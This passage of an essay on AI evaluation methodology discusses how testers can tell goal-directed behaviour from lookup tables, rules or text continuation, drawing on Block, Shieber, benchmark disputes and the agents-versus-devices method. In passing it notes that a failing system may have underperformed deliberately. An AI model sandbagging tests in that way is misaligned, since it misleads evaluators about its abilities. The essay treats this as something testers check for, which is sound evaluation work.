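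Schwitzgebel's reply is more persuasive. He holds that belief requires behavioural tendencies as well as conscious ones, so someone with only the feeling of conviction is at best a borderline believer. His example is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions are systematically racist. Smithies and colleagues answer that Juliet must believe what she says, since otherwise we could not explain why she keeps saying it, and that she also has conflicting beliefs. They may be right about Juliet, because her conviction at least guides her speech. But the Martian's conviction guides nothing, so describing him as having feelings of conviction but no beliefs seems to leave nothing out.

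Smithies and colleagues would respond that we can imagine pain without its usual causes and effects, so we should be able to imagine belief without them too. But pain is a feeling, whereas we attribute beliefs largely to explain what people do, and it is not obvious that feeling should settle what someone believes when it conflicts with their behavior. Smithies and colleagues also claim only that the idea of a wholly irrational believer contains no contradiction, and they take no position on whether there could be one.

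### What a failure tells a tester

Cherniak's argument for a minimum assumed that beliefs without any rationality would yield no predictions. Smithies and colleagues also deny this. We know that people blush when they are embarrassed, so we can explain why a man goes red on realising that his trousers have fallen down without assuming he is rational. An observer could use any regular pattern of irrationality in the same way. This is a fair point, but an observer has to learn such patterns one at a time. Knowing that the man blushes doesn't help us predict what he will do when he hears that a dam is about to break. Assuming rationality lets us form expectations about combinations of beliefs and desires that we have never met before.

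Levin (1988) argues in *Must Reasons be Rational?* that a creature's beliefs and desires can make sense of its behaviour even if it doesn't act on them according to logic and decision theory, by principles that generally get things right, or even by principles similar to ours. She thinks considerably weaker conditions are enough. If she is right, a system may fail a test of good inference and still act for reasons, by principles the tester hasn't thought of.

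An evaluator can leave much of this dispute unresolved. The solitary Martian's beliefs make no intelligible difference to what he does, so beliefs of that kind wouldn't help an evaluator predict what a system will do. They would also be hard to detect in a language model. Smithies and colleagues treat sincere and steadfast assertion by human patients as evidence of conviction, but a language model may assert things simply because its training text contains similar assertions.

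A clear failure supports the conclusion that this goal, combined with these beliefs, does not predict what the system does in circumstances like those of the test. It doesn't show that the system has no beliefs or goals. The system may have lacked the ability to succeed, or may have underperformed deliberately, and a later section covers how to check for both. The failures may also have a pattern. Suppose that the figure on the grid reliably walks to the corner farthest from the key. The system fails a test of whether it wants the key, but the figure's movement is too regular to be random. The tester should then write down the pattern as a new hypothesis, perhaps that the system avoids the key, and test it on new layouts, because the runs that suggested the hypothesis can't also serve as its test.

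### Block's stored table

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that no capacity for sensible behaviour is sufficient for intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason.

Block argues against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He asks us to consider every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour, a vast but finite number. A team of programmers picks out all the sequences in which the second party's contributions make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say at each point, and stores them in the machine. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine randomly picks a stored sequence that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine types the fourth sentence of a sequence that begins with A, B and C.

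The machine will respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The argument also applies to physical behaviour. If a robot's senses have finite resolution, it can receive only finitely many different inputs in a given time, so a large enough table could make it act as sensibly as a person in every situation.

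Block claims only that some ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up each response, rule out intelligence. He allows that Martians whose inner workings are very different from people's could be intelligent.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that looking up answers rules out having mental states. If a computer program could model a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into an equivalent table, without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott argues that we should then grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program, since the table is only an optimised version of it. Suppose a route-planning program works out the best move for every layout of the grid and stores the answers in a table, which then takes the figure to the marked square every time. Whether the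 table pursues the goal, or only preserves the work of a program that did, depends on the sense of "genuine". In the causal sense, it's hard to see how the table could pursue the goal, since nothing in it need represent the square as the outcome to reach.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. McDermott identifies two conditions of the test that help to conceal this lack. The conversation must have a fixed time limit, because otherwise no simple table would be adequate, and the judges must not compare notes, because they might notice that the same table governs all their conversations. Testers of AI systems can remove both conditions by varying the length of their tests and reading transcripts of many sessions together.

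### How large the table would have to be

Block estimated the size of his table. He assumed that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block argued that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was refuting a claim about what intelligence is.

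However, a tester can only meet systems that can exist. In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) accepts Block's logical point but asks how long a conversation a physically possible table could cover. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so the length a table can cover grows only with the logarithm of its storage. Shieber takes 10¹²⁰ bits as an upper bound on the information capacity of the universe and rounds it up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 670, so at roughly one bit per character of English, the table could cover a conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute.

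The estimate gets shorter with more realistic assumptions. In calculations published with his later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber divides the logarithm of the storage by the rate at which speech conveys information, about 16.7 bits per second. A store the size of the universe, packed as densely as he thinks conceivable, could cover 36.6 seconds. If signals also need time to travel between the store and the judge, the limit is 26.9 seconds. A store one mile in radius that holds a terabit in each cubic centimetre could cover only 5.6 seconds. Doubling a store adds one bit to the logarithm, or about 0.06 seconds.

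Complete tables therefore don't undermine a test of any reasonable length, provided the test ranges over all possible inputs.

### Partial memorisation

A system doesn't need a complete table to pass a particular test. Block points out that people in long conversations get bored, misread sentences and wander off the subject. A machine that only had to match them might pass with a few stored conversations and some tricks. Block's example of such tricks is Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist, which had about 200 lines of code and looked for keywords. If a user mentioned a father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

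Random sampling is a partial defence, and Shieber works out how strong it is. Let us say that a system has a general capacity if it responds sensibly in more than half of *all* possible cases, whether or not anyone ever tries them. The tester draws k cases at random and passes the system if it responds sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. Shieber's formula puts the probability that a system without the general capacity will pass at less than e^(−k/16). For 100 cases this is about 1 in 500, for 300 about 1 in 140 million, and for 1,000 about 1 in 10²⁷. (Shieber's own figure for 300 cases is 1 in 10¹⁰, which is smaller than his formula gives.)

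These figures assume that the test cases are drawn at random from all the cases the conclusion covers. Suppose a tester builds every grid from one template, with the key in one of four corners and the door in one of ten positions, either locked or open. There are only 4 × 10 × 2 = 80 layouts. A system could store a route for each, and drawing 1,000 cases would only repeat the same 80.

If the grid instead has 100 squares, and each can be wall or floor, there are 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 10³⁰. A complete table would need a move for each square in each arrangement, with and without the key. At two bits per move and Shieber's density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the table would fill about 500,000 cubic kilometres. Leaving out the many arrangements with no route to the square would not reduce it to a practical size.

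A larger space of possible layouts makes it harder for a system to pass by storing answers, but not by following a short rule. The rule "fetch the key, then go to the door" takes up almost no storage and works in every solvable layout where a locked door blocks the only way through. A system that has memorised the general form of a puzzle can do well on a vast number of puzzles of that form. The tester therefore needs rival explanations of the system's behaviour that make different predictions, as well as many layouts.

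### Claims, controls and pass marks

Before the first run, the tester should write down the goal claim and its most plausible rival, in enough detail to predict moves from each. On the grid, the goal claim might be that the system wants the figure to reach the marked square by the shortest route and believes the text it is given. The rival might be the conditional rule "if there is a locked door, fetch the key". The written claim must include the beliefs, because otherwise the tester can excuse any failure by attributing different ones afterwards. The two claims predict the same moves wherever the key is needed, but different moves if the grid has both a locked door and a shorter route through a gap in the wall, so results from layouts of this kind should count most.

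The tester should then run the test on controls, which are systems whose workings the tester already knows. A *negative control* has no goal of the relevant kind and should fail, while a *positive control* has the goal and should pass. The random policy, the simplest negative control, shows whether the test enforces negative rationality. The memorised script in the table below replays the moves from one successful run with a locked door. The planners are ordinary programs that search for the shortest route to a destination the programmer chose.

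| Control | Locked door, no gap | Gap in place of the door | Locked door and a shorter way through a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Seldom reaches the square | Seldom reaches the square | Seldom reaches the square |
| Fixed rule: key, door, square | Fetches the key and reaches the square | Makes a useless detour to the key | Makes a useless detour to the key |
| Conditional rule: if a door is locked, fetch the key | Fetches the key and reaches the square | Goes through the gap | Makes a useless detour to the key |
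| Memorised script | Succeeds only if the layout fits the recorded moves | Repeats the recorded moves | Repeats the recorded moves |
| Planner with the square as its goal | Fetches the key and reaches the square | Goes through the gap | Goes through the gap |
| Planner with the key as its goal | Goes to the key and stops | Goes to the key and stops | Goes to the key and stops |

Only the layout with both a locked door and a gap distinguishes the planner whose goal is the square from the conditional rule. The planner whose goal is the key plans just as well as the first planner but should still fail, so including it checks that the test detects which goal a system has.

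If the planner with the right goal fails, the test is faulty. The text may not mention the gap, or the limit on moves may be too low. The planner can reveal such faults only if it gets its information from the same text as the model, rather than from a perfect map. If a model outperforms all the negative controls, the rules those controls follow don't explain its behaviour, but a more elaborate rule still might.

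The tester should also fix the pass mark in advance, using the controls to help set it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best negative control takes the right route in half of the layouts, and that the planner, which sometimes misreads the text, does so in 90%. The test has 20 layouts, results on different layouts are independent, and the pass mark is 15. The planner will pass 98.9% of the time and the negative control 2.1% of the time. Now suppose that the model scores 13 and the tester then lowers the pass mark to 13. The negative control would now pass 13.2% of the time, about six times as often, so the model's pass is much weaker evidence.

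No single pass mark is correct. Shieber remarks that stricter or looser thresholds only change how many samples are needed. A tester for whom missing a goal the system has would be worse than attributing one it lacks can reasonably set a lower mark, as long as they set it before seeing the results.

### Combining results

Some systems only imitate goal pursuit, by following a rule or continuing a familiar kind of text. An error-free test of minimal rationality would pass every goal-pursuing system if minimal rationality were necessary for pursuing a goal, and would fail every imitator if it were sufficient. Actual tests do neither, so the tester needs to know how often each kind of system passes.

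Suppose that 80% of goal-pursuing systems pass a test and 20% of imitators do. Before the test, the tester thinks the system is equally likely to be either, so the odds that it pursues goals are 1 to 1. A pass is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 times as likely from a goal-pursuing system as from an imitator, so the tester multiplies the odds by 4 after a pass, which makes them 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A failure would lower the odds to 1 to 4.

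Passing a second, independent test of the same quality multiplies the odds by four again, bringing them to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. The result also depends on the starting odds. A tester who initially thought imitation nine times as likely would end at 16 to 9, or 64%, after the same two passes.

The two tests are independent if, among imitators, those that pass the first are no more likely than the rest to pass the second, and the same holds among goal-pursuing systems. If the second test repeats the first, with the same layouts and wording, and each system always answers in the same way, then every system that passed the first will pass the second, whether it is an imitator or pursues goals. The ratio for the second pass is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

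Many pairs of tests are only partly independent. For example, a second test might use new layouts but describe them in the same puzzle vocabulary. Imitators that passed the first test by drawing on memorised walkthroughs might then pass the second 60% of the time, while goal-pursuing systems still pass 80% of the time. The second pass would multiply the odds by only 0.80 / 0.60, or about 1.3, raising them from 4 to 1 to about 5.3 to 1. A tester who treated the tests as independent would report 16 to 1, overstating the odds threefold. A second test adds more evidence if an imitator would need a different trick to pass it.

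Pass rates have to be estimated from controls, and a small number of controls gives only a rough estimate. If 2 out of 10 known imitators pass, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2.5% to 56%. Even if the 80% rate for goal-pursuing systems is exactly right, a single pass could then multiply the odds that a system is pursuing goals rather than imitating by anything from 1.4 to 32. With 100 imitators and 20 passes, the range narrows to between 2.7 and 6.3, provided that those imitators resemble the kind the system under test might be.

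## Why human-style reasoning benchmarks answer a different question

Everybody agrees that people have beliefs and goals, so a tester could use people as a positive control. Most tests of AI reasoning instead use them as the standard that a system has to match. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, borrow a distinction from Russell and Norvig's textbook between designing AI to perform as people do and designing it to perform rationally. These aims differ because people often reason badly. They also say that language models can look irrational because researchers evaluate them by measures other than those their training optimised.

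### What the scores measure

Many benchmarks count correct answers to problems written for people. One is the AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reports that people did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, while the models tested did worse. The 2025 problems may therefore have been easier, and the models may have done well on the 2024 problems because those were in their training text. A count of correct answers can't show whether a model worked out a solution or remembered it.

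Other researchers score whether a system makes the same mistakes as people. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested GPT-3, an early large language model, on classic problems from the psychology of judgement. In the best-known problem of this kind, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and many say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), GPT-3 passed some of the tasks and failed others in human-like ways. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites one study in which the biases of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which training a model to follow instructions gave it biases it had lacked.

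*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models and 16 effects that an earlier study had found in people. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of them, Gemma 4 reproduced five, and the other four reproduced six or seven. One of the effects was omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to a smaller harm from acting. In the scenario that tests for this bias, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but five of the models refused it in only 0.2% to 9.4% of cases. DeepSeek V4-Flash may be the best of the six as a stand-in for human survey respondents, but its high count doesn't show that it reasons best. A low count doesn't show good reasoning either, since a system that answered at random would reproduce none of the effects.

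Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, went further and fitted a language model to human choices. Researchers have tested it on the two-step task, among other tasks. A first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and a second choice there may bring a reward. If a reward follows one of the rare transitions, a player who simply repeats whatever was rewarded will make the same first choice again, while a player who plans with a model of the task will switch, because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the reward. People range from non-planners to planners, and Centaur reproduced this spread when playing by itself.

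*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, notes that the two-step task has no human baseline comparable to a proportion of correct answers. The usual score measures how well a model predicts what people chose. Centaur's score was 0.51, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each human choice. This corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.51), or about 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing between two options. A system could score well by predicting people's bad choices, whether or not it would choose well itself. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) discusses whether prediction amounts to explanation in cognitive science more broadly.

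Researchers can also measure success relative to human test-takers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed for this purpose. On each turn the player sees a grid of coloured cells and takes one action. The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning, so has to find the goal as well as reach it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all.

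For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the system took, and squares the result. In a five-level game, level 1 counts for 1/15 of the score, level 2 for 2/15, and so on. A system that completes all five levels but takes four times the baseline number of actions on each scores (1/4)², or 6.25%. A system that matches the baseline on the first level, which is deliberately easy, and then gets stuck scores 1/15, or 6.7%. The system that finished the game gets the lower score, even though it gave much better evidence of pursuing a goal.

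At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and models from three other developers scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. For these official scores, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no special harness. A harness is the program that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. Its designers can add instructions or tools that raise the score on these games without making the model better at anything else.

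In the foundation's early trials, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that the model could perceive the game well enough, and that a harness can supply strategy that the model lacks. A tester who attributes a goal based on such a score should therefore say whether the goal belongs to the model alone or to the model with its harness.

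### Human-like and rational systems

A system can be human-like without being minimally rational, and the reverse. The table below gives a case of each combination.

| | Minimally rational | Not minimally rational |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | People who refuse the vaccine in the omission-bias scenario. They make a mistake, but they draw enough other inferences to have beliefs and goals. | Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, which kept a conversation going by matching keywords |
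| **Not human-like** | Qwen 2.5 Max in the same scenario, where it refuses in 0.2% of cases (provisionally, and for this task only) | The random player that the ARC Prize Foundation used to check its games, which had to fail every level after the first in a million steps |

The entry for Qwen 2.5 Max is provisional because one sensible choice is weak evidence and the model may have read about omission bias. Even so, it shows how a human-style test produces a *false negative*. If the model accepts the vaccine because the vaccine carries the smaller risk, its reasoning is sound, but a tester scoring resemblance to people marks it down. The same can happen with puzzles that have several correct solutions, because finding one that few people think of is unusual but isn't a sign of bad reasoning. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) gave such puzzles to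 people and to three recent models, and collected 100 responses from each model for every puzzle and condition.

A *false positive* is a human-like or correct answer produced without valid reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, Lawrence and Maasch (2025) use "reasoning zombie" for a system that behaves like a reasoner but has no valid reasoning process. They argue that imperfect reasoning zombies already exist, and that neither a correct final answer nor a convincing chain of thought is enough to show that a system isn't one.

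Their definition of reasoning differs from Cherniak's in two ways. They require a reasoner to apply its rules exactly, which would exclude much ordinary human thinking. But they let it choose at random which rules to apply, so Cherniak's reasoner who keeps adding another "and p" and never considers the dam would qualify.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple switched from contests to puzzles because they could adjust a puzzle's size without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their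 own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacks of blocks. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on large ones. As the reasoning models approached this collapse, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them an explicit procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The paper concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

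In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that most of this came from the design of the test. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers tested such cases and scored them as failures. For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued that the models understood the solution but stopped writing because it was too long. One wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

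The complaint about River Crossing is correct, and the revised version of the original paper drops the unsolvable cases. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The complaint about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the models' 64,000-token limit. The solution for eight disks, where the models were already failing, takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the first illegal move came at around move 40, long before length could have been a problem.

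Lawsen's remaining explanation is that the models *chose* to stop early. This attributes a goal to them, which requires the same evidence as attributing any other goal. A model might write that it will stop to save space because it has that goal, or because textbooks often cut long lists short that way. To find out, a tester could tell the model that only a complete list is acceptable and see whether it still stops early.

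In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the limit on output length, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, and in most runs they went back and forth between legal positions without finishing. In River Crossing, the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

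Later systems have gone well past eight disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that MAKER, a system built from language models, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. To have an even chance of doing that, a system must make fewer than about one error in 1.5 million moves. Models without such support still fail on some long calculations. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that frontier models solved 1% of deep circuit problems unaided and 88% when they could write and run code. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out such tools, arguing that using software to get an answer doesn't show understanding, any more than solving integrals with software shows that a student can integrate.

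### What a minimal criterion would have concluded

The collapse is only weak evidence against the hypothesis that the system wants the disks on the third peg and believes the rules it has read, because a minimally rational agent needs to get only some of its inferences right. A small, constant error rate per move would also look like a collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete five disks in 73% of attempts (0.99³¹), eight disks in 8% and ten disks in 0.003%. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't change these figures, since one wrong move still makes the attempt fail. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. This rules out unlucky draws as the cause, but a model's most probable next move can also be wrong.

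The models' legal moves are evidence that they took account of the rules. Each move names a starting peg and a destination peg, and at most three of the six possible pairs are ever legal. A system picking pairs at random would make 40 legal moves in a row less than once in a trillion attempts. But a legal move need not bring the disks closer to the third peg, as the two copies of Gemini showed. A tester interested in goals should therefore score progress as well as legality.

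Even steady progress toward a goal can come from following a fixed recipe. Anyone can solve the Tower of Hanoi without knowing where the disks should end up by alternating two steps: moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The recipe is reliable from the standard starting position but not from a scrambled one, so the tester should present scrambled positions and ask for the next move. If the disks are not all on one peg, exactly one of the three legal moves shortens the route to the goal. A system that picks legal moves at random would get 14 or more out of 20 such positions right only about once in 1,100 tests.

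The unsolvable crossings would not have counted for or against the models, because no sequence of moves could satisfy the desire to get everyone across. The appropriate response was to say so, but a scorer who accepts only a list of moves can't give credit for that. Lawsen writes as if the models had recognised that these cases were impossible, but he presents no evidence that they did. The failures with three pairs do count against the models that failed, because that puzzle is solvable and short, even though minimal rationality doesn't require any particular inference.

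The models failed even when they were given the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, yet similar models could write a program that carried it out. This suggests that they could select a method but not execute it reliably. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it doesn't show that they had worked the method out.

### Extrapolation from training text

A model can produce the expected response because its training text describes that response, even if the model lacks the process being tested for. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, call this extrapolation from training text. Their main example is a study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 20 items from a clinical anxiety questionnaire. The model scored in the range for little or no anxiety when it saw the items alone, and in the range for high anxiety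 when it first read about a traumatic event such as an ambush. Adding a relaxation text after the story brought the score partway back down. But GPT-4 had learned from a great deal of writing about how people feel after trauma and relaxation, so it could have produced all of these scores without anything resembling anxiety.

Schulz and Scheuber propose using forecasts to check whether an experiment can distinguish a supposed state in a model from a continuation of the text it read. The tester picks at least two language models from developers other than the tested model's, and gives each one the text that the tested model read and a statement of what the test will measure. Each forecasting model then predicts the result, under several wordings, for a person who has read the text and for a model that has. The tester decides beforehand how close a forecast must be to count as a match, and asks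 the forecasting models whether they already know the study. If the forecasts match the result, the experiment can't make the distinction. If they miss and the result holds up when the experiment is repeated, the result is worth investigating inside the model.

When they applied the probe to the anxiety study, three forecasting models from other developers predicted both the direction and the size of the rise and the fall. The study therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 had an anxiety-like state. In their own new runs, however, the relaxation texts lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by more than any forecasting model had predicted.

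A forecast is no use when the behaviour comes from training rather than from a text, because the forecasting model has no text to work from. Schulz and Scheuber instead suggest using a *told copy*, which is the model before that training, with the training examples or a description of the training in its context. If the told copy behaves the same way as the trained model, the result gives no reason to think that the training did more than a description would. If it behaves differently, the tester must still check on another task that the told copy can use such descriptions at all.

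Schulz and Scheuber then audited 43 published studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. Most had compared the machine with an identical copy that had not gone through the same history, but no study of a machine trained on text had used a forecast or a told copy to rule out extrapolation. In 13 studies the data supported some alternative explanation, and in 12 of those a description, an instruction or a change of wording was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. Schulz and Scheuber classed 27 of the states as untested against extrapolation. Nine others couldn't be due to extrapolation, because the machine had never trained on text or because every condition used the same input. The remaining seven studies hadn't induced a state. Two language models from different developers coded the studies separately and agreed on the class of 41 of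 them, which shows that the coding was consistent but not that it was right.

The audit covered psychiatric claims, but the problem is the same for the figure on the grid. Suppose that the forecasting models read the layout with a gap in place of the door and predict that the figure will go through the gap. When it does, the run can't separate the goal explanation from the text explanation. However, rational behaviour is predictable, which is why Watson's smoke bomb worked, so forecasting models will often predict exactly what a goal-directed system would do. A tester who discarded every predicted success would discard most of the evidence for goals. The forecast is more useful for choosing layouts in advance. If the wording leads the forecasting models to expect a trip to the key when the shortest route goes through the gap, a figure that ignores the key has done something that the text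 explanation didn't predict. (Schulz and Scheuber also describe a test that makes an outcome worthless after training, which belongs to a later section.)

### What human comparison is good for

Human test-takers can show that a task is solvable. If Shojaee and colleagues had first asked people to take six pairs across in a boat for three, everyone would have failed, and someone would probably have discovered that the puzzle was impossible. The ARC Prize Foundation sent games back to their developers when too few people completed them, and watched recordings to see where players got stuck. A tester can check a simple puzzle by computer, but there may be no program that can play a game in which the player has to discover the goal. In that case, people are the only available positive control, meaning a system that the tester knows can pursue such a goal.

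This defence supports using people to check the test, but it doesn't require the AI system to resemble them. People's success shows that the task is possible with human eyes, memory and experience, but a model that receives the same game as a long list of numbers may find different parts of it hard. The tester therefore still has to measure which inferences are feasible for the model. The tester should also score the human runs by the same minimal criteria as the model's. If most people who plainly want to win fail those criteria, the pass mark is too high or the instructions are unclear, and a model's failure is weak evidence that it lacks a goal.

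## Testing whether a goal explains behaviour better than a simpler rule

A system's moves are evidence of a goal only if the goal predicts them better than a simpler rule does. To measure how much better, testers list possible goals, such as reaching the marked square or reaching the key. For each goal, they work out what a mostly rational agent pursuing it would do in each position, including how often it would make a mistake. They do the same for rules that mention no goal, such as "fetch the key, then go to the door". Then they calculate how probable the system's actual moves were under each hypothesis.

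When testers compare a goal with rival explanations of a language model's behaviour, they should include the explanation that the model is only continuing the text in a likely way. They can get this explanation's predictions by having other developers' models forecast the next move in the transcript, much as Schulz and Scheuber did with questionnaire scores.

Suppose that the figure on the grid makes ten moves, each a choice between two squares, and that each move it made had a probability of 0.9 under the goal hypothesis and 0.7 under the rule. The ten moves together are about 12 times as likely under the goal as under the rule, since (0.9/0.7)¹⁰ ≈ 12. If the tester began by thinking the rule eight times as likely as the goal, perhaps because the system had trained on many similar puzzles, the odds are now about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the goal, a probability of 61%. Reaching 20 to 1 would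 take 21 such moves in total.

Now suppose one of the ten moves was the unlikely one, to which the goal hypothesis gave a probability of 0.1 and the rule 0.3. The ratio falls from 12 to 3.2, which leaves the rule ahead by 2.5 to 1. One slip does not rule out the goal hypothesis, as minimal rationality requires, but it counts against that hypothesis more than against the rule, because the goal hypothesis made more confident predictions.

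### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a general method. They describe a *device* by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* by what it optimises. An observer can describe any system in both ways, but one description usually works better. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position. But describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. Orseau and colleagues are therefore using the predictive sense of "genuine",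 so a stored table that always took the figure to the marked square could count as an agent.

The test system was a triangle moving among walls and four coloured balloons on a small grid. A device chooses its next move using only the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. With six kinds of cell and four possible last moves, it can be in 24 situations, and choosing one of four moves for each gives 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible devices. An agent's goal is to reach one particular balloon of the four. Both devices and agents can make mistakes. An agent makes a best move for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε.

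The tester doesn't need to know ε, because the method averages over all values from 0 to 1. If each position has four possible moves and only one is best, an agent with the right goal makes ten best moves in a row with probability 1/11. It produces any particular sequence with one mistake with probability 1/330. Random choice produces any particular sequence with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, which is far lower than either.

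Orseau and colleagues give the two families equal prior probability, so the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agents) / [P(moves | agents) + P(moves | devices)]

where each term on the right is a weighted average over the members of a family. The table below gives their results. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a family gave to the moves, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. The odds in the last column follow from the penalties.

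| What the triangle did | Penalty as a device | Penalty as an agent | Which family it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Devices, by over 250 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Devices, by over 100 billion to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agents, by about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agents, by about 98,000 to 1 |
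| Headed for one balloon, then turned toward the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 if agents may switch goals, 92.1 if not | Agents, by about 700 trillion to 1, or devices, by about a trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Devices, by about 12 to 1 |

(For the wall-following path, the paper also prints a posterior that doesn't match its penalties.)

The 66-step path fits Cherniak's conditions well, because enough appropriate moves can outweigh many inappropriate ones. At least 15 of the moves were not on a shortest route, but the balloon was hard to reach, and the triangle could not have got there by following a short list of reactions to the cell in front of it.

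The path that changes direction is more worrying, because the same moves give overwhelming odds for either conclusion. When the agent family contained only single, fixed goals, the path looked like a very poor attempt to reach any of them. When an agent could occasionally change its goal, the result reversed. Odds of a trillion to 1 therefore mean only that one family predicted the moves much better than the other, and a tester who reports them should also list the hypotheses in each family.

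The winning family may still be a poor explanation, as the random path shows. Giving every move on that path a probability of 1/4 would have produced a penalty of 138.6, lower than either family's. The tester should therefore include random choice as a third hypothesis.

The result also depends on the priors. Suppose the triangle starts out facing a balloon farther down a corridor and walks ten squares toward it. The agent family gives this path a probability of 1/44, which is 1/11 under the right goal times a prior of 1/4 for that goal. The device family gives it only 1/286, because its prior favours no particular response to an empty cell. The odds are therefore 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent, and they would be the same for a ball rolling down the corridor. If the device family instead consisted of four fixed rules such as "always go north", with the same allowance for mistakes, the two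 families would give the path the same probability.

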